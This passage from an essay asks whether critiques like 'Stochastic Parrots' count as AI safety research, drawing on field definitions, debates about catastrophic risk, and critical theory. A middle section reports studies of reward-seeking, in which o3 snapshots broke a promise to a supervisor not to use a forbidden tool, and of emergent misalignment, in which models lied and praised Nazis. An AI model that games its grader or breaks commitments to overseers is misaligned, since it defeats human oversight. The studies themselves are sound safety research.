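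These are good reasons to value remedies and to be wary of repetitive or inflated diagnoses. By themselves, they aren't enough to exclude work without remedies from the field, because useless research can still belong to its field, just as a failed drug trial is still medical research. The rule would also have to require a *tested* remedy, since vague advice is so easy to add, and outsiders often couldn't meet that requirement because they lack the necessary access to commercial models.

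### CSET's definition

One published definition of AI safety, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), appears to require both identifying problems and developing remedies. The short form, which CSET gives in a summary of its introductory series, places AI safety within machine learning research and gives it two aims, finding out what causes "unintended behavior" and building tools that make systems safe and reliable. If each piece of research must do both, a paper that only identifies a cause does not count as AI safety research.

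That reading is unlikely. The sentence describes what an area of research aims to do. Medicine similarly aims to diagnose and treat disease, and a pathologist who never treats anybody is still practising medicine. The series devotes a paper to adversarial examples, which it presents as a major challenge to making systems robust. One of CSET's three groups of safety problems, assurance, is about whether human operators can analyse and understand a system, and work on that can be entirely diagnostic. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* uses three verbs in its definition, "identify, prevent, and mitigate", and presumably nobody expects every paper to do all three.

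"Stochastic Parrots" fits less well with another phrase in the overview, where CSET says that the field "focuses on technical solutions". CSET sets aside questions such as how to train the people who operate AI systems, though it says they deserve substantial attention. Most of what "Stochastic Parrots" recommends, including pre-mortems and consultation with affected people, is not a technical solution. The phrase "unintended behavior" also covers only some of the harms the paper discusses. Developers don't intend a model to repeat stereotypes, but they do intend it to be fluent, and the electricity used in training is not behaviour. The paper therefore fits this definition poorly, but more because of the kinds of remedy and harm it discusses than because of any lack of remedies.

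The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, later wrote a definition with CSET's analysts so that it could count AI safety articles. ETO revised the definition over several rounds as CSET staff used it to label articles, then trained software to imitate their labels. Research counts if it focuses on ensuring that AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. The definition does not require research to propose a remedy. ETO's list of topics that ordinarily count includes undesired bias in AI systems or their data, and ETO says that an article on specific ways a system might violate a set of values would probably count.

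It is still unclear whether "Stochastic Parrots" counts as safety research under ETO's rules of thumb. Reviews of existing work can count as research, which favors the paper, but papers on public policy and papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for the future are less likely to count. Side effects must also follow directly from the actions of a deployed system, which would exclude the energy used in training. The paper's discussion of bias would be the most likely to qualify.

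### An example with invented numbers

Whether a fix is worth more than a diagnosis depends on who will use it. In an invented example, a hiring model wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants a year, and a good repair would prevent 800 of those rejections. If researchers do nothing, there is a 10 percent chance the company will make such a repair anyway. A research team suspects the problem and can afford one project. It can document the harm thoroughly or, at the same cost, build a technical fix and test it on a similar public model. The expected benefit of each project is how much it raises the chance of a repair, multiplied by 800.

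| Who could act | Chance of repair after the diagnosis | Rejections prevented | Chance of repair after the fix | Rejections prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing company with its own engineers | 40% | 240 | 30% | 160 |
| Willing company with no engineers to spare | 15% | 40 | 45% | 280 |
| Unwilling company | 11% | 8 | 12% | 16 |
| Unwilling company, with a regulator that can order repairs | 60% | 400 | 20% | 80 |

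In the first row, the company's engineers can write their own fix once they know about the problem, and a fix designed for another model may not work on theirs. In the second row, nobody has time to write a fix, so a ready-made one is far more valuable. A regulator mainly needs proof of the harm. The ranking reverses twice across the rows, even though the research is the same in each.

The numbers illustrate the reversal but do not show how often each situation occurs. They do support part of the first argument for requiring a remedy. When the company is unwilling and nobody can compel it, the diagnosis prevents only 8 wrongful rejections out of 1,000. The fix prevents 16, which is not much better. A funder would do well to ask any team, including one building a fix, who will use the result. Insisting on a remedy would lead the funder to choose the worse project in the first and last rows.

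### Reserving the term for catastrophe

The history of the term "AI safety" partly supports critics who exclude "Stochastic Parrots" because of its subject. David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, belongs to the community of people who worry that AI could cause human extinction. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that people adopted the term around 2015 to try to make this concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

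Krueger thinks the effort partly succeeded. Yarin Gal, the other research director at the British institute, described his field as AI safety and left out the word "existential". Other people had by then popularised the term "existential safety" to counter the dilution of "AI safety". In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common name for technical work on reducing existential risk. He now finds that people again use it as shorthand for that work, though it also covers a wider set of concerns.

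This gives the narrow definition only limited support. The worry about extinction came before the name, but Krueger says the name caught on because it was broad. His example of the broadening is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote it as being about "unintended and harmful behavior" in real-world systems, but they also say that the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase. If both accounts are right, the term has had two meanings from the start, and neither side can claim that the other took the term over.

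Krueger and the researcher Andrew Critch had earlier proposed separate terms in their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which distinguishes existential safety from the safety of present systems. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), they hold that today's deployed AI poses no existential risk, but that its development raises safety issues whose solutions could matter for existential safety later. Some present problems that are *not* safety issues could also become relevant. Under these definitions a harm can be a safety issue without being catastrophic, and critics who want a label for extinction risk alone can use "existential safety".

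Other well-known statements give catastrophe priority without excluding other work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that defines machine learning safety as research to make the technology's adoption more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", the latter being, roughly, improbable disasters. Häggström calls the difference between AI ethics and AI safety "mostly one of emphasis", and says that safety work is characterised mainly by a focus on existential risk. A paper on stereotypes would be far from the centre of the field on either account, but neither excludes it.

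The same is true of a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI. He told CNN that year that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports that when the magazine asked whether he stood by this, Hinton answered that superhuman AI was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres later quoted the answer without this addition.

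Hinton was comparing the seriousness of two problems. A fire brigade sends more engines to a burning factory than to a burning car, but it counts both as fires. His remark is a reason to put more resources into one problem, but it doesn't justify a definition of safety that excludes the other without some reason to think that calling both "safety" would do harm.

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Paul Christiano gives a reason to distinguish alignment research from companies' current uses of it. Christiano works on alignment, which he defines as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10 to 20 percent. In late 2022 he worried that companies were using alignment techniques to make their products extremely inoffensive. People who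 found those products annoying might then turn against alignment itself, and a "vague public conflation" of alignment with such products could undermine efforts to keep AI from killing everyone. A commenter gave the example of Stability AI, which removed sexual images from the data for its image generator. Users objected strongly, and the commenter knew of someone who bought expensive hardware just to retrain the model.

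Casper, another safety researcher, accepted Christiano's specific worry but drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought the larger source of hostility was the safety community's failure to engage with present problems, and he reported that sympathetic outsiders had told him they felt dismissed. He called harms short of catastrophe "intrinsically important AI safety issues" and expected work on them to yield tools for preventing catastrophe. For example, making self-driving cars reliable requires better ways to detect unusual situations, and making recommender systems good for people requires learning what they want rather than what they click on.

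Neither man had much evidence about public opinion. Krueger's account of later events somewhat supports Christiano's position. Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology companies have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used that to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He thinks this was easier because early safety work on language models concentrated on racial and gender bias. Some organisations have since renamed the subject "AI security". But Krueger says he isn't sure how well the attack has worked, and opponents of regulation might have found another if the term had been narrower.

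A narrow term could also protect work on catastrophe from competition for money. Bias already has identifiable victims, while extinction has none yet and sounds to many people like science fiction. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, has called the idea "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If people with her view and people with Christiano's shared one budget for "safety", those who agree with Christiano would have good reason to worry about their share.

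Harding and Kirk-Giannini would let work on catastrophe keep its priority only on merit, and they add in a parenthesis that they *suspect* it has no more merit than other ways of reducing harm. This will alarm anyone who accepts even the bottom of Christiano's range. A 10 percent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million, and no estimate of the harm from biased hiring models comes close. But a budget should depend on how much of the risk the research would remove, and estimates of that are far less reliable. The two sides therefore disagree about both the size of the risk and how much research can reduce it. People may argue so hard about the definition of safety research because it can determine who has a say in these disagreements, even though it can't settle them.

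Some evidence bears on whether attention to one group of harms reduces attention to the other. Häggström cites Erich Grunewald's review of various measures of attention and funding, which found that AI ethics gained substantially during 2023, just as extinction risk was getting far more publicity. He also cites an experiment by Daniel Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of dealing with ethical problems. Häggström considers neither conclusive. Both address whether talk of catastrophe hurts AI ethics, while the case for a narrow term requires that AI ethics draw attention away from catastrophe. Still, they count against the assumption that the two must compete for a fixed amount of concern. As the Brown University critics of Carlini's talk argued, research on existential risk now has some very rich backers, so "neglected" may describe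 it less well than it did in 2015.

On balance, it is reasonable to have a term that refers only to catastrophic risk, and "existential safety" is already one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its label. That seems too strong, since researchers can specialise without denying that others do related work. The case for reserving "AI safety" for catastrophic risk is weaker, because most of its advocates' statements are about priorities.

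### Studies that measure a problem without solving it

A more immediate problem with requiring a remedy is that AI safety researchers regularly publish diagnoses without one. A recent example concerns reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model trained this way may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards, whether or not its developers wanted it. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, and in those cases the model behaves identically to one that aims for what they want.

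Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader's preferences or its users' in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of building a list in the programming language Python and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy builds lists the way it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader, and the size of the difference between the copies shows how strongly.

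They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The team attributes this to that model, whose training had been least effective, rather than to the method.

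Højmark and colleagues then tested snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. On some other programming tasks, the increase was smaller or uncertain.

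Højmark and colleagues list their contributions as a definition, a method of measurement and the results of applying it, and they don't offer a fix. They explain that the usual fix, adding training examples in which the grader's apparent preference differs from the real goal, may fail because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well on those examples too. They say that the search for mitigations depends on reliable measurement. Although the harm in the experiment is a broken promise about a file-editing tool, this is AI safety research under any of the definitions discussed so far. It meets the one that requires a link to catastrophe if results from today's models carry over to more powerful ones.

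Research on emergent misalignment raises the same problem. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. They trained a model to write code with security holes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In a control experiment, the team presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and most of the general bad behaviour disappeared.

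Much of the follow-up work is further diagnosis. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule of the narrow training to see whether a model could learn the task equally well without the wider damage, and found no strong examples. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides a benchmark that covers eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It cites other 2026 research in which changing the judge or the scoring threshold substantially changed the amount of misalignment measured in the same answers. Researchers could therefore get an alarming figure or a mild one from the same data, which is a reason to take the worry about exaggeration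 seriously. They responded to that worry by measuring more carefully.

If "Stochastic Parrots" is not safety research because it only identifies problems, then neither is the study of o3. Almost nobody who works on the risks of advanced AI would accept that conclusion. A critic can drop the requirement that safety research offer a remedy or find a relevant difference between the papers.

### The testbed reply

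A study like Betley's lets other researchers produce the problem at will, try a fix and see whether the problem shrinks. By August 2025, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) was comparing ways for companies to protect models that their customers retrain. The best overall was to mix safety examples into the training data, choosing examples to which an aligned model and a misaligned one assign very different probabilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty lowered the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method.

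Explaining the harm has helped too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces broad misalignment to a small component of the model's internal activity that exists before the harmful training begins. Blocking that component throughout the training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment, up to 45.4 percent at the highest dose. So a diagnosis published without a fix had led to this one in about a year and a half.

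"Stochastic Parrots" gave other researchers neither a model that misbehaves on demand nor a score that a fix could improve. Its claim that people take fluent text as meaningful may well be true, but a reader who wanted to reduce this effect would have had to design the experiment from scratch. This is a fair criticism of the paper, and a better one than that it offers no solutions.

Results from a testbed can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* examined three remedies for emergent misalignment, including further training on harmless data and adding a prompt that presents the bad behaviour as permitted. All three could succeed in standard tests, but the paper's diagnostic work found that the bad behaviour came back when the test questions contained cues from the original training. Anyone who relied on the standard tests alone would have reported a working remedy, so researchers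 who build fixes can overstate their results as easily as those who raise alarms.

The reply also changes the rule to require a problem that others can measure and work on, and plenty of research in AI ethics provides one. Rolling Stone India describes researchers who asked GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3, to complete "the man worked as" and "the woman worked as". GPT-2 made the man a car salesman and the woman a prostitute. Anyone can run those prompts before and after an attempted fix and measure the difference. A critic who adopts this rule must therefore count such studies as safety research, unless they also require the harm to be catastrophic, in which case the missing remedy was not their real objection.

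The rule would also exclude some of the field's founding works. Häggström recommends Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to newcomers as the "outstanding modern classic" on existential risk. The book argues that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue goals that conflict with theirs, and it contains no experiment that another researcher could rerun to test a fix.

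## The view that critics owe no remedy and need no safety label

Some people who expose harms from AI don't think a critic has to propose a remedy, or don't want their work classed as AI safety. These are separate objections. Bender and her co-authors made many recommendations in 2021, so they mainly object to the label. The argument that critics owe no remedy comes mostly from philosophy.

### Two communities with different histories

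Bender calls the common story of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics ahistorical. She argues that the two were never a single community, so they could not have split.

The record mostly supports her. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes decades of scholarship, in law and in the social study of science and technology, on the values that people build into machines. Research on biased algorithms continues that work. According to Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the phrase "AI safety" caught on around 2015 among people worried about extinction. Neither the researchers studying bias nor the people worried about extinction broke away from the other group.

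Separate origins don't rule out a shared subject, though. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the two as overlapping communities. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, even lists the founding of OpenAI among the technology industry's ethics efforts, and describes OpenAI's aim as reducing an "existential threat". Doctors and sewer engineers both prevented cholera despite their different histories. Bender's argument therefore shows that AI ethics did not split off from AI safety, but not that a paper on biased models falls outside Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which depends on the research's aims.

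The disagreement about substance became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

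Their reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". This is probably the most important difference between the critics and much of the safety community. A safety researcher typically asks what a system might do and then tries to change it. If an employer uses scheduling software to underpay its staff, changing the software may be the wrong place to start. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, mention such wage theft along with wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. They want policymakers to rely on scholarship that investigates such harms, including "social science and theory building".

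More recently, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has questioned the other half of the label, arguing that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. If she is right, that is a problem for the term "AI safety". But loose terms can still mark out useful fields. "Vehicle" covers both bicycles and lorries, and people who study vehicle safety specify which one they mean.

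### Gebru and Torres on the origins of AI safety

Gebru and Torres make a stronger claim about history in their 2024 paper, the one Häggström objected to. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these look forward to enhanced humans, space settlement or superhuman machines. Others are about reasoning well and doing the most good, including for people in the distant future. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the thinking behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which sought to "improve" populations by controlling who had children. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* repeats the paper's conclusion that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes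 survive in the AGI movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

In the abstract, Gebru and Torres also argue, separately from their points about eugenics, that nobody can adequately test AGI for safety. Engineers can test a system with a specific application because they know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions, but AGI has no such specification. This is a traditional kind of safety argument, and it comes with a remedy, which is to build well-scoped systems instead, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Evaluators can test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but passing those tests provides little evidence about dangers that nobody thought to test for.

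In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan replies to the historical argument. Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without stating them. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both expect AI to transform the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold any one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to settle space.

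Torres also fears that longtermists would sacrifice living people for imagined descendants. Brennan answers that almost everybody cares about future people to some extent, since most victims of climate change have not been born. Longtermists who put AI ahead of climate change do so because they think AI is more likely to cause extinction, and Brennan says "the philosophy doesn't really enter into" this disagreement.

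Brennan makes the stronger argument about the history. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, but pointing that out doesn't refute a statistical test. A field's origins can be a good reason to check whether old prejudices still influence its priorities, but someone still has to check. The argument about testing is more useful to critics of AGI, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics.

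### Four roles for computing research

Abebe and colleagues take a less combative position. They reject "solutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems by itself, but they think computer scientists can help people who want far-reaching social change. They describe four roles for computing research in this work, none of which requires the researcher to propose a remedy.

Computing research can serve as a *diagnostic* by measuring a problem. Latanya Sweeney, for example, found that searches for first names associated with African Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records. Abebe and colleagues defend such work even when the studies offer no computational solution, though they warn against confusing diagnosis with treatment. The extent of homelessness, for example, is well known, but the will to deal with it is missing. They also warn that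 a measurement can become a target. When an employer selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of another, American regulators treat this as strong evidence of discrimination, and some employers now aim for the 80 percent and overlook other kinds of bias. "Stochastic Parrots" is only partly diagnostic, because it collects other people's measurements and adds none of its own.

Research acts as a *formalizer* when it forces people to say exactly what they want. Suppose a charity can give a subsidy to one of two households. It would cut the first household's risk of financial ruin from 90 to 80 percent and the second's from 30 to 5 percent. A charity that wants the fewest ruined households should help the second, where the risk falls by 25 points instead of 10. One that wants to protect whoever is worst off should help the first. These figures are invented, but Abebe's earlier work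 on income shocks found that switching between two reasonable goals of this kind can completely reverse the order in which households get help. "Stochastic Parrots" does no formalizing and is skeptical of the attempt because it requires the developer to take sides. Abebe and colleagues see an advantage in writing that choice down where other people can contest it.

The third role is *rebuttal*, or showing what technology cannot do. For example, American immigration authorities planned to use an algorithm to predict which visa applicants would contribute to society. A group of computing scholars explained that no computational method could measure this reliably, and the authorities later dropped the plan.

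Some rebuttals are mathematical. A risk score is well calibrated if, of the people who score 60 percent, 60 percent go on to do what the score predicts. A calibrated tool for predicting rearrest might give everyone a score of either 60 or 10 percent and label those with 60 as high-risk. In a group of 1,000 people, 500 of whom will be rearrested, it has to label 800 as high-risk, including 320 who will not be rearrested. In another group of 1,000, only 200 of whom will be rearrested, it has to label 200, including 80 who will not be. So among people who will not be rearrested, the tool wrongly flags 320 of 500 in the first group, or 64 percent, and 80 of 800 in the second, or 10 percent. Unless predictions are perfect, some disparity of this sort follows whenever calibrated scores are applied to groups with different underlying rates, whether an algorithm or a human judge makes the predictions.

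"Stochastic Parrots" best fits the role of rebuttal, since its arguments about meaning and bias both concern what language models and technical fixes can't do. One risk of a rebuttal is that people may hear "this doesn't work" as "this doesn't work *yet*" and try to improve the technology. Abebe and colleagues quote the sociologist Kevin Haggerty, who wondered whether critics who called surveillance cameras ineffective "would be thrilled" if the cameras worked. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, which weakens objections that depended on their mistakes but doesn't answer objections about who controls them.

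The last role is *synecdoche*, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes software that American agencies use to administer welfare, housing and child protection. Eubanks cares mainly about poverty, but a book about algorithms reaches people who would never read one about poverty policy. "Stochastic Parrots" similarly uses the Maldives to present an old injustice, that poor countries suffer from rich countries' pollution, as a fact about language models. The danger is that readers remember only the technology. When a Finnish start-up had prisoners label text to train a classifier, the coverage came mostly from the technology press, which treated it as a story about AI, although cheap prison labour is far older than computers.

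### Deciding not to build

People who demand a technical fix can take for granted what a critic wants to dispute. If a critic says that the police should not use facial recognition, someone who replies "How would you make it more accurate?" has assumed that the police will use it. Some researchers call this the solutionism trap. A team that starts from a piece of software can consider more and more of its surroundings, such as the officers who use it and the courts that rely on it, without ever asking whether anyone should have built it.

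Abebe and colleagues credit Nabil Hassein with first pointing out publicly that making facial recognition equally accurate for all racial groups is very different from restricting its use by the police. On this view, perfectly accurate software would make unjust policing more effective, so the best alternative to a bad algorithm might be "no algorithm at all". By contrast, Green finds that ethics work throughout the technology industry treats AI as inevitable, which leaves "better building" as the only ethical choice.

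The conference that published "Stochastic Parrots" in 2021 held a plenary discussion on the subject in January 2020. In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) linked the choice of problems researchers should address to the question of how societies can decide together which technologies they "need and want". They put this to the audience as a question and did not offer a rule for when to refuse.

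Not building a system is a remedy that prevents every harm the system would have done, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a fix prevents only the harms its designers looked for. Safety engineers likewise prefer removing a hazard to guarding people against it. But not building the system also deprives everyone of its benefits, and the remedy fails if somebody else builds the same system.

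Refusal has worked in several cases that Abebe and colleagues describe, including the visa algorithm. Several American cities have banned police use of facial recognition, and many policymakers gave up on paperless electronic voting after computer scientists showed that they could not make it both secure and anonymous. In each case, a public authority could decide for everyone under it. Large language models were different in 2021 because several companies were building them. If Google alone had stopped, its customers could have gone to a competitor, so its refusal would have given up the benefits without preventing much harm. Stopping all the companies would have taken a law or an agreement, and "Stochastic Parrots" says very little about either.

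Users can also refuse to use the technology. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) advised an audience of humanities scholars to resist calls to use "AI" in their teaching and research. Individuals can adopt this remedy on their own, but it presumably has little effect on the companies unless very many people do.

People who worry about catastrophe can hardly object that "don't build it" is not a remedy, since Yudkowsky proposes not building advanced AI. They may think it a bad idea for the language models of 2021, but that would be a disagreement about how harmful those models were, and only examining the harms could settle it, if anything could.

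### Whether criticism must be constructive

Suppose a critic has no remedy at all, not even refusal. Two philosophers in the tradition of critical theory, which studies society in order to change it, have taken up the question. In his 1969 essay "Critique", Theodor Adorno argued that criticism practically defines democracy. The separation of powers means that each branch of government may criticise the others and so limit the despotism "to which each of them, without any critical element, gravitates", in a translation on the comics blog The Hooded Utilitarian. A constitutional court, for example, can strike down a law without drafting a better one. Adorno regarded the constant call for "constructive" criticism as a way to make criticism harmless. Raymond Geuss later asked the question outright in the title of an essay, *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*

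The case for answering no can be put in five steps:

1. To criticise something is to judge that it falls short of some standard.
2. Such a judgement can be correct even if the critic knows of nothing better. A diner can tell that the soup has gone off without being able to cook.
3. The lack of an alternative is therefore no evidence that the criticism is wrong.
4. The people who ask for constructive criticism are often the ones in charge of the thing criticised, and they decide which suggestions are practical. "Stop doing this" rarely qualifies.
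5. A rule that criticism must be constructive would therefore tend to exclude the most far-reaching criticism, whether or not it was correct.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth generalises about people's motives and is sometimes false, as when an engineer asks a critic for help. But it fits the dispute at Google fairly well, because the company that sold the technology also judged whether the paper had said enough about mitigation.

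Geuss's recent work suggests a similar attitude to thinking in general. He took the title image of his book *Tracks in Chaos* from Heidegger's *Holzwege*, the tracks that forest workers cut, which often lead nowhere beyond the work itself. In *Paths to Nowhere* (Prosser, 2026), the interviewer suggested that the image stands for purposeful activity with no promise of a destination, and Geuss said he liked several things about it.

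Philosophers have objected that a critic needs at least some idea of what would be good. Freyenhagen (2008), in *No easy way out*, sets out the problem for Adorno, who held that we cannot know the good in our present society. Adorno's theory makes value judgements. If justifying a value judgement requires knowledge of the good, as calling a sculpture bad seems to require some notion of a good one, then Adorno can't justify his own. Freyenhagen lists four ways out. A defender could say that:

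- the theory makes no value judgements after all;
- Adorno can appeal to the good despite his pessimism;
- a critic can justify a judgement without such an appeal;
- each judgement needs only a justification in its own context, and no general theory.

Freyenhagen rejects the first and leaves the other three open. According to New Left Review's *Critique without Reason*, the philosopher Peter Gordon takes the second and finds in Adorno a standard of human flourishing that critical theory needs even to identify what is wrong. In *Impure Theorizing in an Imperfect World*, Verovšek similarly complains that Geuss's realism lacks the foundations that social criticism needs.

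This is a serious problem for somebody who condemns a whole society, but a much smaller one for Bender and colleagues, because nearly everyone already accepts the standard they need, that a wrongful arrest is bad. Applying that standard also doesn't require a remedy. Someone can know that the police should not have arrested a man over a mistranslated greeting without knowing how to build a better translator.

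A more practical objection is that criticism without an achievable alternative can leave people with nothing to choose. A hospital may admit a patient at night who speaks a language none of the staff know. It helps the doctors to know that machine translation can be fluent and wrong, but they still have to choose between using the software, asking the patient's ten-year-old daughter to interpret, and waiting until morning. If critics have faulted every option without comparing them, the doctors may ignore the criticism. Brennan makes this complaint about Torres, calling Torres's vision of a better society "opaque at best". Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines.

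Critics can answer that they often lack the power or knowledge to offer an alternative, just as outside researchers often lack the access to fix a commercial model. A patient who receives a bad translation, for example, can only report what went wrong.

Both sides have a point, because what critics owe depends on what they are asking for. A critic who only reports a harm owes evidence that the harm is real, but one who says that everyone should stop is proposing a course of action and ought to say something about what would be lost by stopping. Brennan's question is therefore a fair one to ask Torres. Bender and colleagues at least partly met this standard when they considered what Deaf people might lose if researchers backed away from larger models.

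### What critics would gain and lose from the label

Critics who call their work AI safety could get governments to listen and could receive some of the money that, according to Lazar and Nelson, companies were putting into safety research. This resembles synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. A critic of welfare policy gets more readers by writing about algorithms, and might get a meeting with a minister by writing about AI safety.

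If a critic's work is labeled safety research, funders may turn the critic's question into one that engineers can answer. "Should the welfare office rank claimants by computer?" becomes "How accurate is the ranking?" The second question is worth asking, but a good answer to it could help the office keep a system that the critic wanted to abolish. Some critics think a focus on technology shifts the question in this way even without the word "safety". Abebe and colleagues quote Sebastian Benthall, who calls AI ethics' preoccupation with engineers and technology companies a "moral smokescreen" for deeper problems with corporate power.

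Refusing the label would not protect them from this, because much the same has happened to the word "ethics". Green describes how technology companies adopted it, publishing principles and appointing boards that could not veto projects. An outside researcher who worked with Twitter on online harassment came to think that the company cared more about "deflecting criticism" than about solving the problem. The human rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a coalition founded by large technology companies, in 2020, saying that the role of civil society there was shrinking and that it had not seen the partnership change its members' attitudes. Access Now had no power over the companies, and a different name for the coalition would not have changed that.

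The label's prestige is also unreliable. Krueger recalls a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite. A critic who adopted the label for its prestige could later find that another term was more respected.

Calling the work safety research probably matters less for some kinds of work than for others. A team that measures whether a model insults one group more than another loses nothing by using the label, since the measurements will be the same. Someone who argues that an agency has no right to rank people at all has more to lose, particularly if the grant requires a prototype.

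## Environmental cost: whether the estimates held and what publishing them changed

Research that identifies a harm can be useful even when it is partly wrong, but its errors can also lead people to work on the wrong problem. People who worry that such research tends to exaggerate can cite the best-known carbon figure in "Stochastic Parrots", which was far too high. The paper had taken the figure from an earlier study, and researchers at Google corrected it in April 2021, the month after the conference. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 by then, and that training emitted nearly twice as much carbon as the mistaken figure.

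### The 284-tonne estimate

Bender and colleagues reported that training one model with architecture search, in which software tries thousands of model designs and keeps the best, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. They put the average person's emissions at about 5 tonnes a year, so on these figures one search emitted as much as 57 people do in a year.

The estimate comes from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. The 2021 paper says that they ran the search themselves, but Google had run it, and they worked out its emissions from Google's published description. Their general method was to train well-known models for up to a day on ordinary graphics chips and measure the power draw. They multiplied this by the training times that developers had reported, added 58 percent for cooling and other overheads, and assumed the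 average emissions of American electricity. BERT came out at 1,438 pounds, less than one passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco. The search came out at 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. (These and most later figures are in CO2 equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.)

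### Google's correction

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Their group included everyone who had run the search, so they knew what it had involved. They found that the estimate was 18.7 times too high for an average data centre and 88 times higher than Google's actual emissions.

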